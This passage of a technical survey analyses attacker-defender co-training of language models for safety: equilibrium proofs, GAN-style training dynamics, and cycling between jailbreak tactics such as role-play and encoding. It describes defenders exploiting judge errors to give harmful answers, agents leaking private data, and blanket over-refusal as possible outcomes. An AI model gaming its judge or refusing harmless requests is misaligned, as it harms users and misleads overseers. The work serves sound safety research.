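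| Learning attacker, no weights | 22.9 | 32.9 | 36.7 | 40.1 |
| Learning attacker, weights on attacker only | 14.1 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 40.8 |
| Learning attacker, weights on both models | 17.8 | 31.3 | 43.7 | 48.0 |

The frozen attacker keeps writing new tasks throughout training, so the difference between the second and third rows comes from the attacker's learning. This is a better control than Self-RedTeam's static training, which may have included no disguised prompts. The attacker's learning cut attack success by 8 points on Agent-SafetyBench and 6 on MSB. Most of the improvement over the original model came from training against the frozen attacker, which accounted for 18 of 26 points on Agent-SafetyBench and 22 of 28 on MSB.

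Weighting only the attacker's updates gave the lowest attack success rates, but the agent planned slightly worse than the original model. Weighting both models' updates made the agent somewhat less safe but much better at planning and tool use.

The benefit of co-evolution also depends on the kind of attack. On AgentDojo, the success rate of injections fell from 22.2% to 6.7% with the frozen attacker and to 6.2% with the full method, although the agent completed more tasks under attack with the full method (66.5%) than with the frozen attacker (61.4%). On AgentHarm, which consists of plainly harmful tasks, the harm score fell from 50.4 to 30.0 with the frozen attacker and to 6.5 with the full method. Some of the full method's larger drop could be excessive caution, because none of the tests measures how often the agent refuses harmless requests that look harmful.

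## What an equilibrium of the game would guarantee

Every success rate reported so far comes from a particular set of attacks, so a defender that resists them may still fail on others. Liu and colleagues use game theory to prove a claim about all possible prompts. If the attacker and defender in the game behind Self-RedTeam reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every prompt. The proof is only a few lines long, so its assumptions are easy to see.

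### Best responses and equilibria

In one exchange, the attacker picks a prompt $x$, the defender reads it and picks a reply $y$, and the judge gives the defender a score $r(x,y)$ between −1 and 1. The attacker receives $-r(x,y)$. The attacker's strategy $\pi_A$ is a probability distribution over prompts. The defender's strategy $\pi_D$ is a plan for every prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends. The defender's average score is

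$$V(\pi_A,\pi_D)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a fixed opponent. The defender's best response to $\pi_A$ is a plan that maximizes $V$, and the attacker's best response to $\pi_D$ is a distribution that minimizes it. At a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's.

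The defender's replies to prompts that the attacker never sends don't affect $V$, so a Nash equilibrium constrains them only loosely. A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires the defender to give its best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

In a Stackelberg solution, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) learns what it is and then responds. Releasing a model is like this, with the defender as leader, since the developer fixes the model and attackers can study it for as long as they like. In the zero-sum game above, it makes no difference who leads:

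$$\max_{\pi_D}\min_{\pi_A}V(\pi_A,\pi_D)=\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}V(\pi_A,\pi_D)=\min_x\max_y r(x,y).$$

Because the defender sees the prompt before replying, it can prepare the best reply to each possible prompt in advance. The attacker can then do no better than send the prompt whose best reply scores lowest, and that score is the value of the game.

The defender's exploitability is the amount a newly optimised attacker could gain against it, $V(\pi_A,\pi_D)-\min_{\pi_A'}V(\pi_A',\pi_D)$. The attacker's exploitability is defined the same way, with a new defender, and both are zero at a Nash equilibrium.

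### Self-RedTeam's theorem

Liu and colleagues assume that an unsafe reply scores −1, a safe reply scores at least 0, and the defender can always refuse, which is safe and scores 0. They argue by contradiction. Let $(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)$ be a Nash equilibrium.

1. Suppose that the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt $x_0$. That reply scores −1.
2. An attacker that always sent $x_0$ would bring $V$ down to −1. The equilibrium attacker can't gain by switching, so it must already do at least this well, and $V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\le-1$.
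3. A defender that refused everything would score at least 0 against any attacker, including $\pi_A^*$.
4. The equilibrium defender could therefore gain at least 1 by switching to refusal. This contradicts the definition of an equilibrium, so there is no such prompt $x_0$.

The result covers every prompt, not just the ones the attacker usually sends, because the argument only requires the attacker to be able to send $x_0$. So a single prompt that reliably draws an unsafe reply proves that the two players aren't at equilibrium.

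### An attacker that can send anything

Step 2 requires an attacker that can switch to any prompt. Self-RedTeam's attacker only rewrites seed prompts, and its training discourages it from straying far from them. If it can't produce $x_0$, the defender can keep answering $x_0$ unsafely without losing reward.

Liu and colleagues address part of this in an appendix. They treat the format and faithfulness rewards as limits on which strategies each player may use. For example, the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse them. They write that the theorem applies "verbatim" to this constrained game, and that its guarantee covers any attacker within the limits.

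The conclusion is reasonable, but the proof needs repair. The defender in step 3 refuses everything, which breaks the new rule, and the attacker in step 2 sends only one prompt, which may break the attacker's rule. A smaller change of strategy avoids both problems. Suppose the defender has a permitted safe reply to every prompt. Then at equilibrium it scores at least 0 on every prompt the attacker sends. If it answered $x_0$ unsafely, the attacker would gain by replacing one of its usual prompts with $x_0$. So the guarantee extends to every prompt that the attacker can write and is allowed to swap in. In Self-RedTeam, those are roughly the faithful rewrites of the seeds.

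In practice, training enforces the limits only through rewards and penalties. Liu and colleagues note that as the weight on these grows, the solution approaches that of the constrained game. They don't account for the KL penalty or the supervised fine-tuning term, which also affect the outcome of training.

The game also consists of one prompt and one reply. It can cover conversations if $x$ stands for everything written so far, but the attacker would then need to be able to produce any conversation, including the defender's earlier replies.

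### A judge that is always right

In the theorem, "safe" means that the judge gives a score of at least 0. Suppose that for some prompt a refusal scores 0, a useful safe answer scores 0.7, and a harmful answer that the judge misclassifies as helpful scores 0.9. The harmful answer is the best response, so a subgame-perfect defender must give it, and a better-trained defender is more likely to find it. The attacker won't expose the mistake, because its reward for that prompt is −0.9.

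Self-RedTeam's actual reward adds another difficulty. If the harm and refusal terms have equal weights, a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge labels harmless scores 0, as described earlier. The answer therefore counts as safe under the theorem, even though the judge has correctly labelled it harmful.

### A refusal that costs nothing

Step 3 relies on a fallback reply that scores at least 0. Liu and colleagues consider this realistic because most reward models used in safety training rate both harm and helpfulness, so they score a refusal as safe but unhelpful. Any safe reply with a non-negative score can serve as the fallback, and it can differ between prompts.

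In some of the agent games, the agent doesn't always have a safe option that scores higher than an unsafe one. In ARLAS, the web-agent scheme described earlier, the agent scores −1 for leaking private details and also −1 for failing its task. On a task the agent can't complete, leaking doesn't lower its score, so a best response could include leaks. In AgentSafeEvo, the agent always has such an option, because it scores 0 if it stays safe but fails the task.

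### An equilibrium that training reaches

Liu and colleagues describe the theorem as a statement about the safety of an equilibrium, "not a guarantee of convergence to one", and acknowledge that an exact equilibrium with no harmful replies is hard to achieve in practice. They use the theorem to motivate training both players, because mutual adaptation could lead to an equilibrium, and a fixed opponent cannot adapt.

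They also suggest that their training gets close to an equilibrium, citing the defender's near-perfect record against its own attacker. But exploitability depends on the best attacker anyone could train. The abliterated Llama still failed on many WildJailbreak prompts, so by the reverse argument above, it was not at an equilibrium of the unrestricted game, unless the judge scored those replies differently in training. Later sections discuss the training dynamics, which determine whether longer or better training would reach an equilibrium.

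### Defenders that answer at random

The proof treats the defender as giving one fixed reply to each prompt. Language models usually sample their replies, and for them the same reasoning shows only that the average score is non-negative:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\ge 0\quad\text{for every }x.$$

Wen and colleagues point out this weakness, and a small example shows how much it matters. Suppose there are only two prompts, a plainly harmful request and an ordinary question about household chemicals. The best possible reply to the harmful request is a refusal, which scores 0. A useful answer to the question scores 1, and a careless answer with dangerous instructions scores −1.

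The attacker always sends the harmful request, and the defender always refuses it. If asked the chemicals question, the defender would answer usefully 90% of the time and dangerously 10% of the time, for an average score of $0.9-0.1=0.8$. This is a Nash equilibrium. If the attacker switched to the chemicals question, the defender's score would rise from 0 to 0.8, so the attacker has no reason to switch. The defender gains nothing by improving its answer, because the attacker never asks the question. An ordinary user who does ask it gets dangerous instructions one time in ten. With these scores, the share of dangerous answers could rise to 50% before the average fell below 0 and the attacker had a reason to switch.

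The problem can't occur on prompts that the attacker sends, since replacing the dangerous answers with useful ones would raise the defender's score. But a trained attacker would never write most of what real users ask.

### Close to an equilibrium

No training run reaches an exact equilibrium, so it is more practical to ask what an approximate one guarantees. Suppose that neither player could gain more than $e$ by changing strategy alone, and let $v$ be the current value of $V$.

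1. By refusing everything, the defender would score at least 0. It can't gain more than $e$, so $v+e\ge0$, or $v\ge-e$.
2. By always sending some prompt $x$, the attacker would change the average score to $\mathbb E_y[r(x,y)]$. It can't gain more than $e$ either, so $\mathbb E_y[r(x,y)]\ge v-e$.
3. Together, these give $\mathbb E_y[r(x,y)]\ge-2e$ for every prompt $x$.

For a harmful request whose safe replies all score 0, the average score is the negative of the probability of an unsafe reply, so this probability is at most $2e$. If $e$ is 0.05, up to 10% of the replies to that request could be unsafe. An attacker who sent it 20 times would then have up to an 88% chance of at least one success, assuming independent attempts. To keep the chance below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the probability per attempt would have to be about one in 100,000, and $e$ about one in 200,000.

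A developer can't easily check that $e$ is this small. Training a new attacker against the finished defender gives only a lower limit on what the best attacker could gain, and training a new defender against the finished attacker has the same limitation. The bound is useful mainly because it shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as an adversary makes more attempts.

### Always refusing as an equilibrium

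A defender that refuses every prompt is safe but useless, and it can still be part of a Nash equilibrium. La Malfa and colleagues analyse the simplified game of the theorem, in which a refusal scores exactly 0 on every prompt. A defender that refuses everything gets $V=0$ whatever the attacker does, so every attacker is a best response to it. If the attacker sends only prompts on which no reply beats a refusal, such as plainly harmful requests, the defender can't gain by changing its strategy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

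They contrast this defender with an "oracle" that gives the best reply to every prompt, refusing harmful requests and helping with everything else. The attacker also does best against the oracle by sending only harmful requests, because any other prompt lets the defender score above 0. So the same attacker can be in equilibrium with either defender, and training on its prompts doesn't favor the oracle.

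These two equilibria both give the defender an expected payoff of 0, since every Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game has the same value. La Malfa and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe them as the lowest and highest of the defender's expected payoffs. The defenders differ only in how they treat harmless questions, which the attacker never asks.

The always-refuse equilibrium depends on a strong condition on the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues consider attackers close to a reference attacker that concentrates on prompts where refusal can't be beaten. They prove that $V$ changes by at most twice the total variation distance between two attackers, which is the share of probability that one would have to move to match the other. If an attacker moved 5% of its prompts to harmless questions, then under this bound the defender might gain up to 0.1 by answering them. Always refusing would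 then be only nearly optimal, so they also require that the defender can gain nothing at all. Their result shows that training could end at blanket refusal, but not how likely that is.

If some of the attacker's prompts must be harmless, refusing everything is no longer a best response, because the defender could gain by answering the harmless ones.

If the attacker can also choose which harmless prompts to send, the equilibrium rules out over-refusal. The attacker would switch to any harmless prompt that the defender refused, so at equilibrium the defender refuses none. This guarantee needs the same premises as the safety result, including an accurate judge and an attacker that can write any harmless prompt.

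The reward that Self-RedTeam uses in training rules out blanket refusal in another way. Against a defender that refuses everything, an attacker choosing freely would send harmless prompts, because refusing those earns the defender less. The defender would then earn more by answering them. So La Malfa and colleagues' result applies to the simplified game but not to the game with this reward. The heavy over-refusal of Self-RedTeam's Llama models without hidden reasoning must have had another cause, such as training that stopped short of equilibrium or a judge that labelled harmless prompts as harmful.

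### What other schemes prove

Other work on attacker–defender training uses different solution concepts. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) analyse a zero-sum game between two separate models and call their method GPO. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) model red teaming as a conversation, which they call the Red Teaming Game. The table also includes the schemes described earlier.

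| Scheme | Solution concept | Result | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Nash equilibrium, zero-sum | At equilibrium, the average score on every prompt is at least 0 | The attacker can send any prompt, and a safe fallback exists |
| MAGIC | Subgame-perfect equilibrium | At equilibrium, every reply the defender might give scores at least 0 | A safe fallback and a highest-scoring reply exist for every prompt |
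| AdvGame | Nash equilibrium, general-sum | There is exactly one equilibrium | The players can set the probability of each text freely |
| GPO | Approximate Nash equilibrium, zero-sum | The average strategies approach equilibrium | Each player optimises exactly in every round, with a fixed reward |
| Red Teaming Game | Approximate Nash equilibrium | The solver converges to it, according to Ma and colleagues | The players combine strategies from a population |

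Wen and colleagues' theorem for MAGIC fixes the problem of random replies. For any prompt, the highest available score is at least 0, because the fallback scores at least 0. If the defender sometimes gave a lower-scoring reply, its average would fall below that highest score, and it would do better to stop. A best response therefore uses only the highest-scoring replies, all of which are safe. In the chemicals example, the defender would have to give the useful answer every time. This also rules out blanket refusal wherever the judge scores a helpful answer above a refusal.

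The proof uses only the requirement that the defender already gives the best reply to every prompt, which is most of what a developer would like to establish. The same guarantee would hold for a defender trained without an attacker, if all its replies were optimal. In practice, the attacker matters because it finds prompts where the defender's replies are not optimal, but there is no guarantee that it will find them.

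A language model also can't satisfy the conclusion exactly, because it gives at least a tiny probability to almost every possible text. Unless the software cuts off unlikely words, some unsafe reply is always possible. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. MAGIC's training only approximates it, because the defender is trained only on what the current attacker writes.

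### One equilibrium in a general-sum game

In a general-sum game, one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. Such games can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and it can matter who commits first. Paulus and colleagues avoid multiple equilibria in AdvGame through their choice of objectives. The defender's problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt, whose solution doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt. Each of these problems has a single best solution, and so does the attacker's problem once the defender's solution is fixed, so the two players' solutions together form the unique Nash equilibrium.

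The result assumes "tabular" strategies, in which each player can set the probability of every possible text separately. A neural network can't do this, because an update that changes one reply also changes many others. So the theorem identifies a single target for training but doesn't show that a network can represent or reach it.

Uniqueness also isn't safety. It comes from a penalty that keeps each player close to its reference model, and with such a penalty the best defender has the same form as the ideal attacker described earlier:

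$$\pi_D^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request half the time, scoring 0, and complies half the time, scoring −1. With $\beta=0.1$, the equilibrium defender complies about once in 22,000 replies. With $\beta=0.5$, it complies 12% of the time. In both cases, neither player can gain by changing its policy.

### Average strategies and populations

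Zheng and colleagues' theorem is about the path to equilibrium. In each round, each player moves towards whatever works against the opponent's latest strategy, and a KL penalty limits how far it moves. Over many rounds, a player that learns this way scores on average almost as well as if it had used the best single strategy throughout. When both players of a zero-sum game do so, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. The remaining distance is the Nash gap,

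$$\max_{\pi_D'}V(\pi_A,\pi_D')-\min_{\pi_A'}V(\pi_A',\pi_D),$$

which equals the sum of what the two players could gain by switching. After $T$ rounds, it is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt T$, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

The theorem describes a different algorithm from the one used in the experiments. It assumes that both players start with uniform distributions over all texts, optimise perfectly in every round, and return the average of all their past strategies. In the experiments, they start from trained models, improve by PPO and return the latest models. For methods of this kind, the constant in the bound also typically grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of options. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $e^{1151}$ possible 100-token prompts, so the bound would guarantee a gap below 0.1 only after hundreds of thousands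 of rounds. Real training could converge faster, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to.

Zheng and colleagues also reward the attacker for novelty, and the theorem treats this reward as a fixed part of the game. In their method, the reward depends on every prompt written so far, so the game keeps changing. A novelty reward can also weaken the safety guarantee, because the attacker may get a higher reward for an unusual prompt than for a familiar one that does more damage.

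Their analysis explains why some such term is still useful. Without it, the equilibrium attacker sends only the single prompt on which the defender does worst. An equilibrium by itself therefore doesn't require varied attacks, and the collapse described earlier is compatible with one. Zheng and colleagues study a version that adds an entropy bonus of weight $\gamma$, for which the best attacker is

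$$\pi_A^*(x)\propto e^{-\mathbb E_y[r(x,y)]/\gamma}.$$

This attacker sends every prompt at least occasionally, so a bad reply to any prompt lowers the defender's expected reward. At an exact equilibrium, the Nash condition is therefore as strict as subgame perfection. In practice the guarantee is weaker, because a bad reply to a very rare prompt barely lowers that reward.

Ma and colleagues' Red Teaming Game has two levels. At the lower level, each model builds a sentence token by token. At the upper level, each sentence is a move, and the players take turns over several rounds, so an attacker can fail at first and succeed later. The solver keeps a population of attackers and defenders, standing in for human red-teamers with different backgrounds. It searches for the best mixture of them to reduce exploitability, and it rewards diversity among the attackers.

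Ma and colleagues justify using a population with the "spinning top" hypothesis. It holds that in many games, strategies of middling skill beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, while the strongest strategies do so much less. The name comes from the shape of a plot with skill on the vertical axis and the amount of cycling on the horizontal axis. They report that red teaming fits this pattern, so a player needs varied opponents to improve beyond middling skill.

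The best mixture of the defenders in a population is an equilibrium only against the attackers in that population, and an attacker outside it may still beat the mixture. The solver can search for such an attacker by training new players, but as with any measured exploitability, a failed search may only mean the search was too weak.

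## What generative adversarial networks teach about the dynamics

The equilibrium results describe where training could settle, but give little indication of whether it will. Researchers have more than a decade of experience with that question from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two neural networks against each other, usually to produce realistic images. Bullwinkel and colleagues reward their attacker and defender with opposite signs of the same score, and call this analogous to the two networks in a GAN.

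### Two networks and one objective

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample, such as a picture. A discriminator $D$ receives a sample $x$ and estimates the probability that it came from the real data and not from the generator. The two networks pull one objective in opposite directions:

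$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{data}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb E_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. If both networks could represent any function, the game would have a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ for every sample.

Goodfellow and colleagues also prove that training reaches this solution, but the proof assumes that the discriminator becomes optimal after every generator step and that training adjusts the generator's distribution directly. In practice, training adjusts the generator's weights, and their experiments gave the discriminator only one step per generator step because that took the least computation.

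### The simplest unstable game

Problems with the dynamics appear even when each player chooses only one number. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to minimize $f(x,y)=xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximize it. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard et al., 2018) shows that a GAN with a linear generator and a linear discriminator reduces to a game of this kind.

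Suppose both players take a gradient step of size $s$ at the same moment:

$$x'=x-sy,\qquad y'=y+sx.$$

The squared distance from the solution is then

$$x'^2+y'^2=x^2-2sxy+s^2y^2+y^2+2sxy+s^2x^2=(1+s^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

The cross terms cancel, so the squared distance grows by the factor $1+s^2$ at every step, wherever the players are. With $s=0.1$ the factor is 1.01, so after 100 steps the squared distance has grown by a factor of $1.01^{100}\approx2.70$ and the distance by a factor of about 1.64. The players have circled the solution about one and a half times while moving outwards. A smaller step only slows this down. With $s=0.01$, the same growth takes about 10,000 steps.

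This example has no noise. Each player's gradient is exactly right for the opponent's current position and becomes wrong only because the opponent then moves.

If the players take turns, the second player responds to the first player's new position, so $y'=y+sx'$. The quantity $x^2+y^2-sxy$ then stays constant, which is a special case of a result in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019). Starting from $x=1$, $y=0$ with $s=0.1$, their distance from the solution stays between 0.976 and 1.026. The players stay bounded for any step size below 2, but they circle the solution without ever reaching it. Gidel and colleagues show that the average of their positions approaches the solution, at a distance that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

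### What happens in real GANs

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin found the same circling in a GAN with one weight per network (*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, 2018). The real data sit at a single point, the generator places all its samples at another point, and the discriminator is a straight line. The discriminator's slope pushes the generator toward the data and keeps steepening until the generator arrives, so the generator overshoots and the process repeats on the other side.

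They then asked which training methods converge locally, meaning that training reaches the solution if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps. Unmodified GAN training converges locally if the real and generated samples spread smoothly over the whole space of possible inputs. Images don't, because almost all random arrangements of pixels look like noise. The Wasserstein GAN, a popular variant designed to be more stable, generally fails to converge whether or not the samples spread this way, if the discriminator gets a fixed number of steps for each generator step. Adding noise to the samples or penalising the discriminator's slope makes training converge locally in both cases. On large image datasets, unmodified training quickly led to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a narrow range of samples, while the slope penalty kept training stable.

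A proof of local convergence does not ensure that training will be stable from the start. Mescheder and colleagues gave such a proof for a penalty applied only at the real samples. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, used that penalty to train a small network on a dataset containing 1,000 equally common kinds of image, and training diverged early. Training became stable when they also applied the penalty at the generated samples. They point out that the proof assumes the networks are already near the solution, which is very unlikely early in training.

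With both penalties, the original GAN objective trained stably but produced only 693 of the 1,000 kinds of image. An objective that scores each generated sample relative to a real one produced all 1,000. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that a generator trained too long without updating the discriminator would collapse, and attack collapse in language models resembles that failure.

There may also be no equilibrium to reach. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, trained three standard kinds of GAN on two image datasets for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more. At an equilibrium, this extra training would not have lowered the generator's loss. In all six experiments the loss fell rapidly, and the generated images lost their quality completely.

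Farnia and Ozdaglar also prove that some GAN games have no Nash equilibrium. In their example, the data follow a bell curve that is wider than any the generator can produce. The original GAN objective and several variants then have no equilibrium, although other mismatches between generator and data do allow one. A zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender language model always has an equilibrium if texts have a maximum length and the players may choose any probabilities. But it may not have one if the players are limited to strategies that a particular network, or a small adapter, can represent. If there is no equilibrium, Self-RedTeam's safety theorem does not apply.

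Farnia and Ozdaglar respond by treating the game as sequential, with the generator moving first and the discriminator replying. This matches the Stackelberg view of a released defender described earlier. Even if no Nash equilibrium exists, it still makes sense to look for the defender with the best worst-case performance.

### Four remedies and their counterparts

The table gives the distance from the solution in the $xy$ game after 100 steps of size 0.1, starting from $x=1$, $y=0$.

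| Training method | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Both players step at once | 1.64 |
| Players take turns | Between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Both step at once, looking one step ahead | 0.61 |
| Both step at once, with a penalty of $\tfrac12y^2$ on the second player | Below 0.01 |

A developer can also give the players different learning rates. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) proves that, under certain assumptions, GANs reach a local Nash equilibrium when the two networks have separate rates. Mescheder and colleagues found that this did not help their one-weight GAN, which violates one of those assumptions. It does not help in the $xy$ game either. With rates $s$ and $u$, the quantity $x^2/s+y^2/u$ grows by the factor $1+su$ at every step, so the players still spiral outwards.

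Separate learning rates also let the slow player train against something close to its worst case, because the fast player stays close to its best reply. In safety training, this is a reason to make the attacker fast. Tava set the attacker's peak learning rate at ten times the defender's and also gave the attacker many more steps, up to 128 for about every 12 by the defender. The attacks still became less varied. Tava also tried half that attacker rate and concluded that the size of the updates explains little of the loss of variety, but ran each version only once. Pre-training the attacker, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did, is another way to keep the defender from dominating.

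Regularisation is the most effective remedy in the table. For small steps, the penalty $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}y^2$ turns the outward spiral into an inward one when $\gamma$ exceeds $s$. Language models usually use a KL penalty instead, which may be why schemes such as Self-RedTeam can update both roles at once without diverging, although nobody has tested that explanation directly.

The GAN penalty doesn't move the solution, because it favours a flat discriminator and the discriminator is already flat there. The KL penalty does move it, because it pulls the model towards the reference, which is usually the model that needed fixing. If the penalty in the $xy$ game were $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(y-1)^2$, which pulls $y$ towards 1, training would still settle, but at $x=-\gamma$, $y=0$ instead of $x=y=0$. Strengthening the KL penalty to stabilise a run therefore also changes where the run ends up.

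Looking ahead deals with the cause of the spiral more directly. In what Gidel and colleagues call extrapolation, the software takes a trial step for both players, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the original position. In the $xy$ game, this multiplies the squared distance by $1-s^2+s^4$ at each step, so the players spiral inwards. Extrapolation needs two gradient computations per update, but a variant needs only one because it reuses the gradient from the previous step. On a standard set of small images, these techniques improved the usual quality scores by 4–6%. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) gives a related method and proves that the players' final position, not only their average, ends up near the solution of such games.

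*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) trained the generator against the discriminator as it would be after several more updates. This reduced the generator's tendency to leave out parts of the data, probably because the updated discriminator would already have learned to reject samples concentrated in one place. The computation required rises in proportion to the number of simulated updates, but one was sometimes enough.

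The equivalent in red teaming would be to train the attacker against a copy of the defender that had already learned to refuse its current attacks. None of the schemes described earlier does this. Each simulated update would need its own attacker-defender exchanges and a temporary copy of the defender's weights, although with adapters the copy would take little memory. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) applies lookahead updates to language models, but for learning from human preferences. In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025), the defender looks ahead within a conversation. For example, politely redirecting a suspicious role-play avoids an immediate failure but may leave an opening for a follow-up that succeeds. The defender is anticipating the attacker's next message, not its next training update as in GAN lookahead.

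The fourth remedy is a history buffer. *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016) describes how a discriminator trained only on the latest generated images could forget earlier flaws, which the generator could then reintroduce. The fix was to draw half of the generated images in each batch from a store of earlier ones. Replay pools, such as the one in DART, serve the same purpose for a defender, as does drawing attackers from earlier iterations in ARLAS. The $xy$ game can't show this benefit because each player controls only one number and has no earlier skills to forget.

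AdvGame trains each model against a slow-moving average of its opponent. Averaging also helps in the alternating $xy$ game, but there it is the average of a player's own past positions that approaches the solution. Training against a lagging average of the opponent makes the outward spiral in the $xy$ game worse, because each player reacts to where the other used to be. The stability that Paulus and colleagues report must therefore come from an effect absent from the toy game, perhaps a reduction in noise in the exchanges.

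### Where the analogy fails

A GAN's generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel. Text consists of discrete tokens that can't change by small amounts, so an attacker trained by reinforcement learning receives only a score for each finished prompt. Penalties on the discriminator's gradient have no direct equivalent here because the attacker receives no such gradient.

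GANs had a milder version of the sparse-reward problem. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's poor samples so confidently that the generator's gradient almost disappears. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same solution but gives much stronger gradients early on. Dense rewards and attacker pre-training similarly give a language model attacker a useful signal early in training.

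In a GAN, the discriminator is both the generator's opponent and its judge, whereas most attacker–defender schemes use a separate judge that doesn't change. A fixed judge removes one source of instability, because the same exchange always earns about the same reward. The choice of judge still affects the results. When Liu and colleagues replaced WildGuard with the newer Qwen3Guard in Self-RedTeam, 8 of 11 safety measures improved, by an average of 4.0% across the benchmarks. TriPlay-RL also trains its judge, so it is closer to a GAN in this respect and may share more of a GAN's instability.

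A GAN also has a target, so researchers can compare its output with real data and count the missing kinds of image, which is how Huang and colleagues arrived at 693 out of 1,000. Nobody has a list of all possible attacks to check an attacker against. The target also makes mode collapse a clear failure, since the ideal generator covers all the data. An equilibrium attacker, as noted earlier, may need only one prompt, so a better-balanced game could fix mode collapse in GANs without fixing attack collapse. Tava's results support this. From the first iteration, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks, and attacks resembling earlier successes worked 10–15 percentage points more often than those resembling earlier failures. Tava attributes the narrowing mainly to a reward that depends only on success.

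The most important difference is which model the developer keeps. After GAN training, developers usually keep the generator and discard the discriminator. In safety training they release the defender, and the attacker is at most a useful by-product, as it is for Paulus and colleagues, who offer theirs as a red-teaming tool. A generator faces no adversary after training, so it can be useful even if training never reached an equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar's GANs, for example, were already producing good pictures before the discriminator was frozen. A released defender is in the same position as that frozen discriminator, because it stays fixed while people keep searching for attacks.

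### Which lessons survive

The most general lesson is that two models can keep cycling without converging even when every gradient is exact, so more data per step won't necessarily stop the swings in success rate seen in co-training. The last checkpoint also isn't necessarily the best, so a developer should save several and choose among them using attacks not used in training.

Remedies that change the order, speed or memory of training (taking turns, separate learning rates, lookahead and history buffers) carry over best to language models, because they don't depend on how the players produce their output. However, lookahead is still almost untried in red teaming. Regularisation carries over with the bias described above. Remedies that rely on the discriminator's slope or on comparison with real samples don't carry over, and the best recent GAN results depend on them.

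Farnia and Ozdaglar's test also carries over, and is more useful for defenders than it was for GANs. In co-training, it is the exploitability check described earlier. The developer should start some of the attackers afresh, because an attacker that collapsed during training may miss the defender's remaining weaknesses.

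## Cycling and forgetting during training

Joint training can fail to make progress because gradient updates spiral, as in GANs, or because the models cycle through tactics. In the second case, the attacker drops a tactic once the defender resists it, the defender loses that resistance while training on something else, and the attacker returns to the old tactic. Each update improves a model against its current opponent, but after many rounds neither model is better than it was at the start.

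### Four patterns in a cross-play table

A developer can't detect this from the success rate against the current opponent, because that rate also rises and falls in a healthy run. The developer needs saved copies of both models from every stage, and a cross-play table with a row for each attacker and a column for each defender. Each row shows how one fixed attacker fares as the defender trains. The invented rates below are for the earliest attacker against four successive defenders.

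| Pattern | First attacker's success rate against defenders 1 to 4 | Newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 50%, 20%, 10%, 5% | Beat earlier defenders more often than old attackers did |
| Convergence | 50%, 10%, 10%, 10% | Gain almost nothing |
| Forgetting | 50%, 10%, 25%, 45% | May use any tactic |
| Cycling | 50%, 10%, 50%, 10% | Return to earlier tactics |

Forgetting is a fault in the defender alone. It becomes cycling only if the attacker goes back to exploit it.

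Such a table also shows the convergence pattern when the attacker has stopped learning, so a developer who sees it still has to train a fresh attacker and check exploitability. A table that averages over tactics can also hide a cycle. If resistance to role-play falls while resistance to encoded requests rises, the average may hardly change. A separate table for each tactic would show both shifts.

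### A cycle with two tactics

Suppose the attacker has two tactics, role-play and encoding (writing the request in a cipher, for example), and the developer can train a defender on either one. These are the invented success rates:

| | Defender trained on role-play | Defender trained on encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play attacks | 5% | 60% |
| Encoding attacks | 50% | 10% |

The cycle starts with a defender trained on role-play attacks. The attacker does best by switching to encoding, which succeeds 50% of the time. The defender then trains on encoding, and the attack success rate drops to 10%. The attacker switches back to role-play and succeeds 60% of the time, until the defender retrains on role-play and the rate drops to 5%. Both models are then back where they began. A developer would report a success rate of 5% or 10% if training stopped after a defender update, and 50% or 60% if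 it stopped after an attacker update.

Neither player can settle on a single tactic, so the only equilibrium is a mixed one. If the attacker uses role-play with probability $p$, the two defenders do equally well when

$$5p+50(1-p)=60p+10(1-p),$$

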